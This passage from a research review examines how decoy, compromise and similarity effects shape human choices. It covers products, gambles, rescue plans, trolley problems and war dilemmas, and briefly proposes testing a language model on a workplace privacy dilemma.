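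Simonson's paper also reported a new study of 95 people choosing between paper shredders. The more expensive of two models was chosen by 21% of people, and by 36% when the list included a decoy. If half of the participants saw each list, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The shredders differed in price and sheet capacity, so the study doesn't address choices without numbers.

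The condition about prior preferences is reasonable and could explain the Kool-Aid result. People may split evenly between cherry and grape because half firmly prefer one and half the other, not because each person is undecided. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that earlier research had studied only people who were close to indifferent between the options. The effect may always have been limited to such people, even if popular accounts left that out.

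The gambles are harder to explain this way. Frederick and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the probabilities as percentages or as wheels. The preference for the safe gamble was weaker with wheels, so a decoy should have had more room to change choices. Hardly anyone chose the decoy in either format, so people apparently noticed that it was worse than the target. Under this explanation, the effect should have been at least as large with wheels as with percentages, but there was almost no effect with wheels.

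Later, Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, tested the effect with real movies. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, they met all of Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions and still found an effect of precisely zero. A decoy is therefore unlikely to work when the conditions are not met, but it may still fail when they are. Researchers also have to check the conditions independently of the result, because otherwise they could blame any failure on a preference that nobody measured.

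An earlier meta-analysis, Heath and Chatterjee's *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (1995), found that decoys violated IIA for both lower-quality and higher-quality targets, but violated regularity only for higher-quality ones. A decoy for the lower-quality brand changed the odds between the two brands without raising that brand's share. Some individual experiments don't fit this pattern. Simonson's $1.90 beer and Frederick's $350 television were both the lower-quality option, and both gained more than ten points. The meta-analysis also draws on studies in which nearly every product was described with numbers, and it would overstate the effect if researchers had left failed attempts unpublished.

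Most of these experiments asked people to imagine buying something rather than observing real purchases. Devine (2025) notes a growing suspicion that such tasks exaggerate the effect, because in real markets other biases act at the same time. One is anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first number they see.

### Are numbers what matters?

Numbers make it easy to see that one option has more of something than another, and pictures can too. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) compared visual differences of degree, such as the size of a bottle, with differences of kind, such as color. They preregistered all but one of their experiments, publishing their predictions and analysis plans before collecting the data.

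In the first experiment, about 1,500 people chose between photographs of a large and a small bottle of olive oil, both full. They read that larger bottles cost more and that same-size bottles cost the same. The decoy was a partly empty bottle of the same size as the target. In later experiments, people chose between scarves, between logos for a company, and between arrow signs for a front gate. The scarf decoy was another fabric in a similar color, the logo decoy had uneven letter spacing, and the sign decoy had a distorted arrow. The shares below exclude people who chose the decoy.

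| Target | Kind of difference | Share without decoy | Share with decoy | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bottle | Degree | 42.5% | 69.9% | 1.14 |
| Small bottle | Degree | 57.5% | 80.1% | 1.09 |
| Scarf | Kind | 64.8% | 55.2% | −0.40 |
| Logo | Kind | 55.0% | 46.0% | −0.36 |
| Arrow sign | Kind | 40.3% | 31.5% | −0.38 |

The bottles produced a larger decoy effect than Frederick and colleagues found with percentages, and it persisted when Brendl and colleagues added price tags, moved the decoy to the side or stacked the bottles vertically. They also found smaller effects with seats at different distances from two speakers and with pool tables of different sizes. In *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), Aviz, a visualization research group, showed people options as dots on a scatterplot. Two experiments gave good evidence of the effect, and a third was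 inconclusive.

The reversal with logos and signs is more convincing than the one with scarves. Of the 1,496 people in the scarf experiment, 577 preferred the supposed decoy to the target when they compared the two directly. Brendl and colleagues removed them from the analysis, but some of those who remained may also have seen the decoy as a reasonable alternative, which would make the result a similarity effect. With the logos and signs, fewer than 2% of the people who saw a decoy chose it. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people group the target with a decoy of the same color or typeface, so the decoy's flaw makes the target less appealing too.

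Another explanation concerns whether the decoy is worse than the target alone or worse than both original options. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* illustrates this with rectangles. Suppose people must pick the rectangle with the largest area. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If people compare widths and heights separately, the target dominates the decoy but the competitor doesn't, because the decoy is wider than the competitor. If they judge area, the decoy is worse than both, because its area is 40 and theirs are each 50.

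The experiments compared rectangles with star-like shapes, whose two dimensions are harder to combine into a single judgment. When shown two stars at a time, people could tell that the decoy was worse than the target much more easily than they could tell it was worse than the competitor. This difference was smaller for rectangles. When people then saw three shapes arranged in a triangle, only the stars produced a decoy effect. Earlier studies had reported a reversed effect with rectangles in that layout.

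The same problem could arise with Dana's dilemma. A model that simply added the invented scores would get 11 for disclosing, 11 for withholding and 7 for the group message. The group message would score lower than both, so it would give the model no particular reason to favor disclosing over withholding.

But a decoy can work even when most people prefer both original options to it. When Frederick and colleagues gave the chances as percentages, 79% of people preferred the safe gamble to the target, a 28% chance of $33. Presumably at least as many would have preferred the safe gamble to the decoy, a 28% chance of $30, which is also worse than the target. Yet adding the decoy raised the target's share from 21% to 37%.

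Rath and Marupudi (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* that the attraction effect depends on how difficult the comparisons are. In their first experiment, people saw three discs of different sizes, each with a price printed on it, and had to find the lowest price per unit of area. The decoy was near the smaller disc in half the trials and near the larger in the rest. Among people who chose either the target or the competitor, the target's share averaged 59%, compared with the 50% expected if the decoy had no effect. The analysis included only 30 people, but the effect was clear.

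The second experiment used fractions, which are numerical but can be hard to compare. Rath and Marupudi varied how much harder it was to compare the decoy with the competitor than with the target, and found a decoy effect in one condition but not the other. Numbers therefore don't guarantee the effect, and it can occur without them, as it did with the olive oil bottles. The effect is more likely when people can easily see that the target is better than the decoy but have trouble comparing either with the competitor.

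### The compromise effect

Neither of the 2014 papers was designed to test the compromise effect, and their failures don't automatically count against it. The effect doesn't require people to notice that one option dominates another. They do have to see that one option lies between the other two, but they can do that without numbers if the options have an obvious order. For instance, sharing one medical detail clearly lies between sharing nothing and sharing a whole file.

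The effect still varies between experiments. In 2019 Cataldo and Cohen reported experiments in which the added option lowered the share of the option it was meant to help, for both the compromise and decoy effects. In their account, how the options are listed influences whether people compare them one attribute at a time or weigh each option as a whole. Simonson and Tversky had already shown with cassette players that a middle option can take most of its share from one extreme and little from the other. A single average for the compromise effect would hide such differences. Most of the original evidence also came from products with prices or other numbers, including the calculators, batteries and cameras, so support for a compromise effect in choices written entirely in words is weaker than the size of the original results suggests.

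### Dilemmas written in prose

A typical moral dilemma describes its options in words and gives no scores for honesty, privacy or care, so the closest consumer evidence comes from experiments with verbal descriptions. The effect disappeared when Frederick and colleagues removed the quality numbers and kept the words, and Yang and Lynn found it no more often than chance would predict with meaningful verbal descriptions. If people respond to dilemmas as they do to products, the average decoy effect should be small or absent, and much smaller than the shifts of 0.8 to 1.0 in the experiments with numerical gambles and televisions.

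Some dilemmas should be more susceptible to decoys than others. The effect is most likely when the decoy is an obviously worse version of one action and the choice between the two original actions is hard. Telling the whole crew about Dana's seizure is worse for her privacy than telling one supervisor, because more people learn her secret, and a reader can see this without any numbers. Choosing between lying to the supervisor and breaking a promise to Dana is harder, because the two differ in kind and few readers would agree on how to weigh them against each other. Experiments on human ethical choices test this prediction more directly than experiments on consumer products can.

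Describing the options in prose could also produce a repulsion effect. If a model sees messaging the group and telling the supervisor as two ways of spreading Dana's secret, the group message could make telling the supervisor look like gossip, and the model might withhold the secret more often. Language models might also not show the difference people show between numbers and words, since they receive both as text.

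## Dominated options in human ethical choices

Dominated options can change people's choices when other people's welfare is at stake, much as they do when people choose between beers or gambles. In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) found this effect in three experiments, though it varied widely between scenarios and sometimes went in the opposite direction.

In the first ethical experiment, students read that a hurricane had destroyed most of the houses in a small town, and they chose one of three rescue plans. Each question came in two versions:

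| Plan | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% chance of saving 25 people | 40% chance of saving 25 people |
| B | 30% chance of saving 33 people | 30% chance of saving 33 people |
| Decoy | 40% chance of saving 22 people | 25% chance of saving 33 people |

Plans A and B save almost the same number of people on average, 10 and 9.9. The target is the only plan that dominates the decoy, which is A in version 1 and B in version 2.

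### Three options every time

The design comes from Wedell's 1991 experiments with money gambles. Many decoy studies, including some with trolley problems, compare a list of two options with a list of three. Wedell always offered three options and changed which of the other two the decoy favored, so the length of the list couldn't explain a change in choices. Hao and Lewis cite Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp's *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (2022) to support this precaution. Because the two decoys favor different options, the gap between versions should also be about twice the effect of one decoy. A test of a language model on Dana's dilemma could use the same design, with the group message as the third action in one version and the false assurance in the other.

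If the odds of choosing A over B change with the decoy, the choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The design can't test regularity, because no participant sees A and B without a decoy. It also can't show whether both decoys affected choices or only one did.

As a control, Wedell included a third option that both A and B dominate. In the hurricane question, a 30% chance of saving 20 people would be one. It gives people no reason to favor A over B or B over A, so moving it closer to either should not change which of them people choose.

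Each person answers both versions, and each pair of answers falls into one of four groups:

- **Consistent choice:** the person picks A both times or B both times.
- **Target reversal:** the person picks the target both times, which means A in version 1 and B in version 2.
- **Competitor reversal:** the person picks the competitor both times, which means B in version 1 and A in version 2.
- **Decoy choice:** the person picks a decoy at least once.

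People who can't decide between A and B will sometimes switch by chance, so target reversals alone don't prove that the decoy did anything. Wedell used competitor reversals as a check on this random switching, and Hao and Lewis turn the comparison into a single number:

$$\text{pairRST} = \frac{\text{target reversals}}{\text{target reversals} + \text{competitor reversals}}.$$

To see why 0.5 is the right benchmark, suppose someone always picks A or B, and picks A with probability p in version 1 and q in version 2. If the two answers are independent, a target reversal has probability p(1 − q) and a competitor reversal has probability (1 − p)q. If the decoy makes no difference, p equals q, so the two reversals are equally likely and the measure is 0.5, even for someone who picks A nine times out of ten. Dividing the probability of a target reversal by that of a competitor reversal gives the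 odds of A in version 1 over the odds of A in version 2. The logarithm of that ratio is the log-odds shift between versions.

The measure ignores everyone who chose consistently, which helps when groups differ in how consistent they are. For example, *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions* sorted choices between products into the same four categories. People with autism made fewer target reversals than a comparison group, but they also made more consistent choices, so the lower count doesn't by itself show that decoys affected them less. However, the measure can be high because of a small minority of answers.

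### Gambling with money and with lives

Hao and Lewis first repeated Wedell's experiment with 150 psychology students. They then gave 51 students rescue plans with the same numbers, so that a 40% chance of winning $25 became a 40% chance of saving 25 people. Each student answered ten pairs of questions. The table gives the paired measure for both experiments and for Wedell's original data.

| Third option | Wedell's gambles | Repeated gambles (150 students) | Rescue plans (51 students) |
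|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy worse than the target on one attribute | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Decoy worse than the target on both attributes | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Control, worse than both A and B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

A value of 0.84 means about five target reversals for every competitor reversal. If both decoys worked equally well, each shifted the log-odds by about 0.83, compared with 0.33 for the repeated gambles. These shifts are for individuals, and a group's totals will shift less when many of its members have firm preferences. The 95% intervals for the rescue plans run from 0.73 to 0.90 for decoys worse on one attribute and from 0.56 to 0.90 for those worse on both. The control's interval, 0.18 to 0.58, includes 0.5, so its low value may be chance.

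Most pairs of answers were consistent. Hao and Lewis put target reversals at around 10% to 15% of pairs for the rescue plans and around 20% for the gambles. The students answered roughly 280 pairs with a decoy that was worse on one attribute, so the 0.84 figure is probably based on only a few dozen reversals.

The paper's figures for these rates also conflict. A separate comparison gives average target reversal rates of 20% for rescue plans and 15% for gambles, the opposite order. For the rescue plans, the main text describes the control's rate of target reversals as the lowest, but an appendix gives it a higher rate than any real decoy. The paired measure clearly indicates a decoy effect, but it is uncertain whether people reverse more often when lives are at stake than when money is. Hao and Lewis also ran the two experiments at different times and did not randomly assign students to them,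 so the two groups may have differed.

A larger problem is that the rescue plans closely resemble gambles. A student could multiply the chance of success by the number of people without considering whose lives are at stake. Hao and Lewis acknowledge that some students may have done this and overlooked that choosing one group means abandoning another.

### Prisoners, laptops and pollution

The next two experiments used larger samples of US adults, recruited online, and a wider range of scenarios. Many attributes weren't numerical, so Hao and Lewis first had 57 students compare four levels of each attribute in pairs. They kept an attribute only if more than half of the students ranked its levels in the same order.

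Experiment 2 had 475 participants, who saw the two versions of each scenario a day apart. Experiment 3 had 456, who saw both versions in one session among 16 filler scenarios. For Experiment 3, Hao and Lewis widened the gaps between prices and between robbery victims' ages, because the earlier gaps had seemed too small to matter to people. They left some scenarios out of the main analysis, including one about rescuing a survivor, in which more than 40% of people chose the decoy. The table shows the paired measure for decoys that were worse than the target on one attribute.

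| Choice | Attributes in conflict | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom an out-of-control car should hit | Type of injury, probability of injury | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Vehicle for urgent medical supplies | Speed, pollution | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Prisoner to release | Motive for robbery, risk of reoffending | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Rescue plan | Lives saved, chance of success | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Prisoner to release | Motive for robbery, victim's age | 0.54 | 0.61 |
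| Laptop to buy | Price, treatment of workers | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Boots to buy | Price, treatment of workers | 0.24 | 0.82 |

The rescue plan is the only scenario carried over from the student experiment, and its effect was smaller in these larger samples. With decoys that were worse on both attributes, the effect was 0.61 in Experiment 2 and 0.51 in Experiment 3, down from 0.76 among the students.

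The decoys had a modest overall effect on choices. When the decoy moves, an option's share changes by roughly the difference between the rates of target and competitor reversals. In Experiment 2, when the decoy was worse on one attribute, people made target reversals in 22% of pairs and competitor reversals in 15%, a difference of seven points. When it was worse on both attributes, both rates were 23%, so there was no overall effect. In Experiment 3, about 80% of pairs were consistent, and the difference was about five points with either kind of decoy.

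Memory probably weakened these results. In both experiments the decoy effect was clear the first time people saw a scenario and absent the second time. Someone who remembers choosing laptop A when the decoy favored it may choose A again, even though the decoy now favors B. Huber's students also seem to have repeated their earlier answers.

The result for the boots is the hardest to explain. In Experiment 2, competitor reversals outnumbered target reversals by about three to one. Hao and Lewis suggest that the prices were too close together, so people focused on how the companies treated their workers. That could make one pair of boots much more popular than the other and both kinds of reversal rarer, but it would not favor competitor reversals. Something else must have drawn people away from the target, possibly a similarity effect, in which some buyers saw the decoy as an acceptable substitute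 for the target. After Hao and Lewis widened the price gap, target reversals outnumbered competitor reversals by more than four to one. Changing the prices by a few dollars may therefore reverse the apparent effect, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The decoys had strong effects for laptops, boots and deliveries, even though only one attribute in each choice, price or delivery time, was a number. The other was described in words. The treatment of workers ranged from using child labor to paying well and providing health benefits, and pollution ranged from low to very high. These descriptions have an obvious order, so people can see at once that the target beats the decoy. The results count against the idea, suggested by Frederick and colleagues' experiments, that decoys work only when every attribute has a number.

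The choice between prisoners who differed in motive and in the age of their victim came closest to a dilemma written entirely in words. Its results were among the weakest, with 95% intervals of 0.40 to 0.67 in Experiment 2 and 0.50 to 0.74 in Experiment 3. Some participants in Experiment 3 also read an explanation of dominance and were told that some scenarios would contain a dominated option, but this did not detectably change their choices.

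### When people rank the options differently

A decoy is a decoy only for someone who ranks the attributes as the experimenter expects. Everyone agrees that saving 25 people is better than saving 22, but a thief's motive has no such agreed ranking. Hao and Lewis illustrate the problem with three prisoners:

- The competitor robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet.
- The target robbed a child to help his own sick child.
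- The decoy robbed a child to help a sick parent.

Most students in the ranking study found stealing for a sick child more excusable than stealing for a sick parent. For someone who thinks the reverse, the intended decoy dominates the intended target. If that person releases the man who stole for a parent, the experimenter records a decoy choice, even though they picked the better of two similar prisoners by their own standards.

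Hao and Lewis tested how much of the variation between scenarios such disagreements could explain. They simulated 500 people, gave each the rankings of a student drawn at random from the group of 57, and used those rankings to work out how each person would see the three options in each question. If the options still formed a target, a competitor and a decoy, the simulated person answered according to the frequencies in Wedell's data, with an adjusted rate of decoy choices. If the rankings instead made one option the best on the list, the person chose it 95% of the time. The simulation reproduced much of the variation in target reversals and decoy choices, but it predicted too few consistent choices and too many competitor reversals.

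This is a plausible partial explanation of why decoys work in some scenarios and not others. It doesn't explain why they work at all, because the simulation takes Wedell's reversal rates as given. Before the main questions, participants in both experiments chose between options that differed on only one attribute. Hao and Lewis then excluded cases where someone hadn't picked the expected best level. This should have strengthened the effects if unexpected rankings were the main reason they were weak, but the results didn't change, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete. The check was rough, though, because it used only each person's top choice and would miss anyone who ranked the lower levels in an unexpected order.

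### Whether a reversal is a mistake

Hao and Lewis argue that reversals aren't necessarily a sign of poor decisions. They rely on *Why contextual preference reversals maximize expected value*, which Lewis co-wrote. That paper treats the comparison with a decoy as useful evidence for someone who can't calculate an option's value exactly. Its model closely reproduces Wedell's results, with reversals for the decoys and none for the control. The reversals disappear when the model calculates values without error.

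Hao and Lewis found some support for this in their data. Students who made more target reversals in the money gambles also chose gambles with a higher average payoff. But part of this link comes from how target reversals are counted. A and B were always worth about $10, so students lowered their average mainly by choosing decoys, and a pair that includes a decoy choice can't count as a target reversal. They found no such link for the rescue plans, where nearly everyone's average was close to the maximum.

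People lose nothing by switching between two options of equal value. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested whether decoys also change choices when switching means accepting a worse option, using gambles with average payoffs of 8 to 17 points. Decoys changed choices when the two main gambles were equal in value or differed by 3 points, but had no reliable effect when the difference was 6 or 9. The result at 3 points depended on excluding people who often chose the decoy. A decoy can therefore lead people to choose a somewhat worse gamble, but probably not a much worse one.

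Participants in the ethical experiments knew that their answers would not affect anyone. Hao and Lewis reply that officials also decide from written descriptions, often far from the people affected, and so are probably open to the same influence. An official may lose nothing by switching options, but the people affected can lose a great deal. For example, a sheriff who finds two prisoners equally deserving of release does no worse by releasing either one, but each prisoner could fairly object if his freedom depended on a third man whom the sheriff was never going to release.

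## Trolley problems and war dilemmas with extra options

In a trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills fewer. Most people approve of flipping a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. Most disapprove of pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, although that also kills one person. Nearly all the evidence for this contrast comes from dilemmas with two options. When researchers add more options, people's judgments of the original two often change. The added options are mostly serious alternatives that some people choose, unlike the dominated options in Hao and Lewis's experiments.

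### Pushing, switching and doing nothing

Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, combined the switch and the footbridge in one scenario. They gave each of 168 students one of five lists of acts. Doing nothing always led to five deaths and pushing to one, while the switch led to two deaths on some lists and four on others. Students rated every act on their list from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve). The scale had no zero, so they had to either approve or disapprove of each act. The table gives the average ratings.

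| Acts on the list (deaths) | Students | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push (1), nothing (5) | 43 | −0.70 | | 0.19 |
| Switch (2), nothing (5) | 42 | | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch (4), nothing (5) | 19 | | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push (1), switch (2), nothing (5) | 43 | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Push (1), switch (4), nothing (5) | 21 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

The two three-act lists differ only in whether the switch kills two people or four. Students rated pushing more than a point lower when the switch killed two than when it killed four, and rated doing nothing more than a point higher. When the switch killed four, they rated pushing above doing nothing, the reverse of the order without a switch. (A sentence in the paper attributes this reversal to the other list, but according to the published averages it occurred in this one.) Both lists have three acts, so their length can't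 explain the difference.

Shallow and colleagues interpret the pattern as a similarity effect. They compare the acts by the number of deaths and by how bad the act itself seems. Doing nothing seems least bad and pushing seems worst. A switch that kills two is close to pushing, which kills one. A switch that kills four is close to doing nothing, which lets five die. In both cases, the act closer to the switch lost approval. Approval of pushing fell from −0.70 to −1.33 when the two-death switch was also an option, and approval of doing nothing fell from 0.19 to −0.86 when the four-death switch was. The drop for pushing is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. The drop for doing nothing is stronger statistically but depends on a group of 21 students.

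A similarity effect usually concerns choices. For example, a blue bus takes passengers from a red bus because nobody can ride both. The students, however, could approve of all three acts or none, and most disapproved of each act when the options included the four-death switch. If their ratings show a similarity effect, the added act must have made the act similar to it look worse, which is more than splitting choices between the two.

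The switch is the middle option on both attributes, so a compromise effect should have raised its approval when pushing was added. Instead, approval of the two-death switch fell from 1.07 to −0.95, the largest change in the experiment, and approval of the four-death switch fell from 0.42 to −0.57. This may be a similarity effect, since pushing and switching both kill some people to save others. A simpler explanation is that the switch no longer looks necessary, because pushing would also save the five, with one or three fewer deaths.

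Shallow and colleagues doubt that attention to the death toll explains their results, because it should have made pushing look better on both three-option lists, but pushing looked worse beside the two-death switch. Their argument relies on that drop in approval of pushing, which could be due to chance. Concern about needless deaths may well explain much of the switch's lost approval.

They also cite an experiment by Huebner and Hauser, who added a second side track, identical to the first, with one person on it. Fewer people then chose to divert the trolley. If people had only divided their choices between the two side tracks, the total number diverting would have stayed the same. Perhaps having to pick a victim made diverting the trolley feel more like killing.

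### Unger's extra tracks

The philosopher Peter Unger argued in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that extra options make sacrificing a heavy man to stop a trolley seem acceptable. *When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) quotes one of his examples, in which a trolley will kill six people unless someone uses a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path. Unger expected most readers to object to sending the man. A longer version adds a switch that would kill three people and another that would kill two. Unger expected readers of this version to prefer sending the man to doing nothing, because the intervening options prompt them to think harder about which act does the least harm. He called this view Liberationism.

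Weijers (2015), in *To push or not to push*, tested the idea on 468 undergraduates in New Zealand. They all read that a pedestrian had pushed a heavy man off a footbridge to save five people, and said whether this was morally permissible. The versions differed in what else the pedestrian could have done:

- **Two options:** push the man or do nothing.
- **Three options:** also flip a switch that would kill three large men on a raised side track.
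- **Five options:** also flip a switch that would kill four people, or push a large man who was holding another, killing both.

With two options, 41.8% of students called pushing permissible. The share was significantly higher with three options and exceeded 58% with five. Every student judged the same act, so the extra options couldn't change the result simply by attracting some of the answers.

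A reader commented that pushing one man dominates pushing two, so the five-option version contains a decoy. Weijers agreed that this could explain the difference between three and five options, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Approval had already risen with three options, and because none of those dominates another, a decoy effect can't explain that rise.

Wiegmann and Meyer asked people which option someone should choose. They first used Unger's skater case, then one in which a speed-train is heading for nine workers. The long list of options for the train case included four acts between pushing one man and doing nothing, with death tolls of two to five. The table shows the answers of people who saw only that list or saw it first.

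| Experiment and list | Sacrifice the heavy man | Do nothing | Another act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: skater, two options | 83% | 17% | |
| 1: skater, four options | 75% | 8% | 18% |
| 2: push, two options | 56% | 44% | |
| 2: push, six options | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| 3: push, yes or no | 29% | 71% | |
| 3: push, six options | 71% | 14% | 14% |

In the second experiment, the odds of pushing over doing nothing rose from 1.3 on the short list to 3 on the long list, a log-odds shift of 0.85. Wiegmann and Meyer count this as support for Unger, but the share who chose pushing didn't rise. The choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) but not regularity, and they would look much the same if nobody had changed their mind about pushing. Someone who wants to save the nine workers but refuses to push a man has to do nothing on the short list but can flip a switch on the long one. The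 share doing nothing fell by 27 points, and 30% of people chose one of the four acts in between.

The third experiment provides better evidence. Each person answered both the six-option question and a yes-or-no question about pushing, but the order varied. When the yes-or-no question came first, 29% said that the man should be pushed. When it came second, 74% did. The yes-or-no question was worded the same in both cases, so a different choice of acts can't explain the gap. Some of the gap must come from people sticking to their previous answer, since 71% had just picked pushing from the six options. But that doesn't explain why so many picked it when they had four other ways to save the workers. Only 52% had picked it from the same list in the second experiment, and Wiegmann and Meyer don't explain the difference.

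They suggest three reasons why longer lists might favor pushing. Death tolls are easier to compare than the acts' other differences. A long list also takes more effort to understand, which might encourage people to calculate. And when most of the options are interventions, people may assume that one of them is right, and then find it hard to justify any but the one with the fewest deaths. This last reason resembles Simonson's account of consumers who look for a reason they can defend.

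Training in moral philosophy doesn't seem to protect people from the influence of extra options. In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) gave the push dilemma to lay people and expert moral philosophers. Extra options raised the ratings for pushing overall, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than lay people.

The evidence that ordinary decoys sway philosophers is weaker. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and lay people for five biases, including a decoy effect. Neither group's decoy result was significant on the usual two-sided test. Both were significant on a more lenient one-sided test, but Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for having run five tests.

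### Sacrificing oneself

An option can also affect a verdict after it has been removed. In 2008 Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who made the trolley problem famous, reversed her earlier view and argued that a bystander may not divert the trolley onto one person. She imagined a third option, in which the bystander turns the trolley onto himself. She reasoned that someone who wouldn't sacrifice himself if he could has no right to sacrifice a stranger, even when the third option is unavailable.

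Huebner and Hauser put this three-option case to the public. Of those asked, 43% would have the bystander kill the other person, 38% would have him sacrifice himself and 19% would have him do nothing. Huebner and Hauser took the low last figure as evidence against Thomson. Di Nucci (2013), in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, replied that they had asked the wrong question. Thomson's claim was about how the imagined option should change our view of the original dilemma, so Di Nucci asked 152 people about both cases.

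In the original dilemma, 67% of the people who saw it first would divert the trolley, compared with only 39% of those who had just considered sacrificing themselves. Di Nucci attributes the difference to the option of self-sacrifice, but a control group weakens that claim. People in that group first saw a version with a stranger on each of two side tracks, and 56% of them would then divert the trolley in the original dilemma. The group had only 32 people, and its result did not differ significantly from either of the others.

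The totals suggest a less philosophical explanation, which is that people may have kept their first answer if they could and done nothing if they could no longer sacrifice themselves. Among people who saw the self-sacrifice version first, 37 did nothing, 26 killed the other person and 11 sacrificed themselves. If everyone had followed this pattern, 48 people would have done nothing in the original dilemma, compared with the 46 who actually did.

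The people who answered in the opposite order got the self-sacrifice option only the second time. At first, 30 diverted the trolley, killing the other person, and 15 did nothing. With the extra option, 15 killed the other person, 14 did nothing and 13 sacrificed themselves. The new option drew almost entirely from those who had chosen to kill the other person, which is a similarity effect in the usual sense. Most of the people who wanted to save the five still did, but many now chose to sacrifice themselves instead of the other person.

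### Sparing some of the civilians

A trolley problem leaves little room for compromise, because an act like pushing a man is all or nothing. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) uses a war dilemma that allows a middle option. Country A is certain to win a war against country B and must decide how to end it. Bombing civilians would bring a quicker surrender, and more soldiers would be saved than civilians killed. Country A can bomb as much as possible, not at all, or at a level in between.

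Each of 1,745 people answered 21 versions of the question with different numbers, then answered them all again after a change in the story. Of these people, 71% chose an intermediate solution (a compromise option) at least once. Those who did chose one in 58% of the questions that offered one, which is too often to be explained by occasional slips.

The answers were also consistent enough to fit a fixed ranking of outcomes. Someone's answers would not fit one if, for example, they chose to save 6 million soldiers over 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, but chose to save 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians over 7 million soldiers. If saving more people from either group is always better, the first choice implies that 7 million soldiers rank above 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, which contradicts the second choice.

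Guzmán and colleagues counted contradictions of this kind, including longer chains across several answers. Someone answering at random would typically produce 61. In the main version of the story, 71% of participants and 59% of those who had compromised produced none.

This counts against psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that moral dilemmas are a clash between emotion and reasoning. According to Guzmán and colleagues, the theory treats the emotional response as an absolute ban on harming bystanders, which would rule out compromises. Greene answered that the theory does not rule them out. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, respond that it still can't explain why the compromises are so consistent.

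The experiment is the best evidence in this literature that people can hold a steady moral ranking while their options change. But it could not have detected most of the effects at issue in the trolley studies. None of its questions included a dominated option. The six questions without an intermediate solution put fewer civilians at stake than the other 15, so comparing the two sets can't show whether adding a compromise changes the odds of choosing one extreme over the other. All 21 questions also traded soldiers for civilians in plain numbers, which makes it easy to apply one policy throughout.

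### When an added option should change the verdict

In the model that Guzmán and colleagues propose, new facts can change how a person ranks the possible solutions morally. When the story said that the soldiers had volunteered, the estimated weight on civilians' lives rose from 0.61 to 0.80, where 0.5 would mean caring equally about civilians and soldiers. Adding or removing a solution can change which available one ranks highest, but it doesn't change how the person ranks the others.

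An added option can make a permissible act wrong even if the ranking of the existing options stays the same. Shallow and colleagues cite an example from John Mikhail, who studies moral and legal judgment. A bystander can save five people by diverting a trolley onto a track with one person on it. If an empty side track becomes available, diverting the trolley onto the person is wrong. Killing one may still be better than letting five die, but both are worse than using the empty track.

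Amartya Sen went further and argued that the ranking of two acts can reasonably depend on what other options are available. One reason is that the options can provide information. In Sen's example, you would like to accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, you may stay away because you have learned something about your host. The other reason is that the options can change what an act means. For example, a polite guest may decline an apple because it is the last one.

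Neither reason clearly applies to Unger's tracks. A side track with three people on it gives the reader no information about the man on the footbridge, and it doesn't change what pushing him means. The extra tracks might suggest that the researcher expects an intervention, but this would be information only about the researcher.

The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a case where an extra option does make it acceptable to push a man into a trolley's path. A bystander is permitted to divert the trolley onto the man, which would kill him. Pushing him into its path instead, so that he loses only a leg, becomes acceptable because it leaves him better off than diverting the trolley would. In Weijers's list, the side tracks threaten other people, so pushing the heavy man does not save him from a worse harm.

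Joe Horton's all-or-nothing problem is harder to settle. Two children are about to be crushed, and you can save them only by letting your own arms be crushed. If you could save just one child, doing so would be admirable but not required. If you could save both by the same sacrifice, saving only one seems wrong, since you would be leaving the other to die for no reason. Doing nothing still seems permissible, because nobody has to give up their arms. It seems to follow that if you won't save both, you should save neither, which is hard to believe. Horton's solution is that losing your arms excuses you only if you are unwilling to lose them. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you ought to save both.

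People who think the ranking should stay fixed can reasonably reply that saving one child is better than saving none, with or without the added option. That option gives us a new reason to criticize someone who saves one child, but no reason to wish they had saved none. Whether an act is permissible or blameworthy can therefore depend on the alternatives while the order from best to worst stays the same.

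Describing the acts more fully can resolve Sen's examples. Taking the last apple and taking one of several are different acts, so a person who does only one of them hasn't reversed a preference. Without a limit, anyone could excuse any reversal this way, so John Broome counts two acts as different only if it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. A guest can explain why the last apple is special, but someone who would push the heavy man only when there are side tracks has to explain why the number of tracks should affect whether the man is killed.

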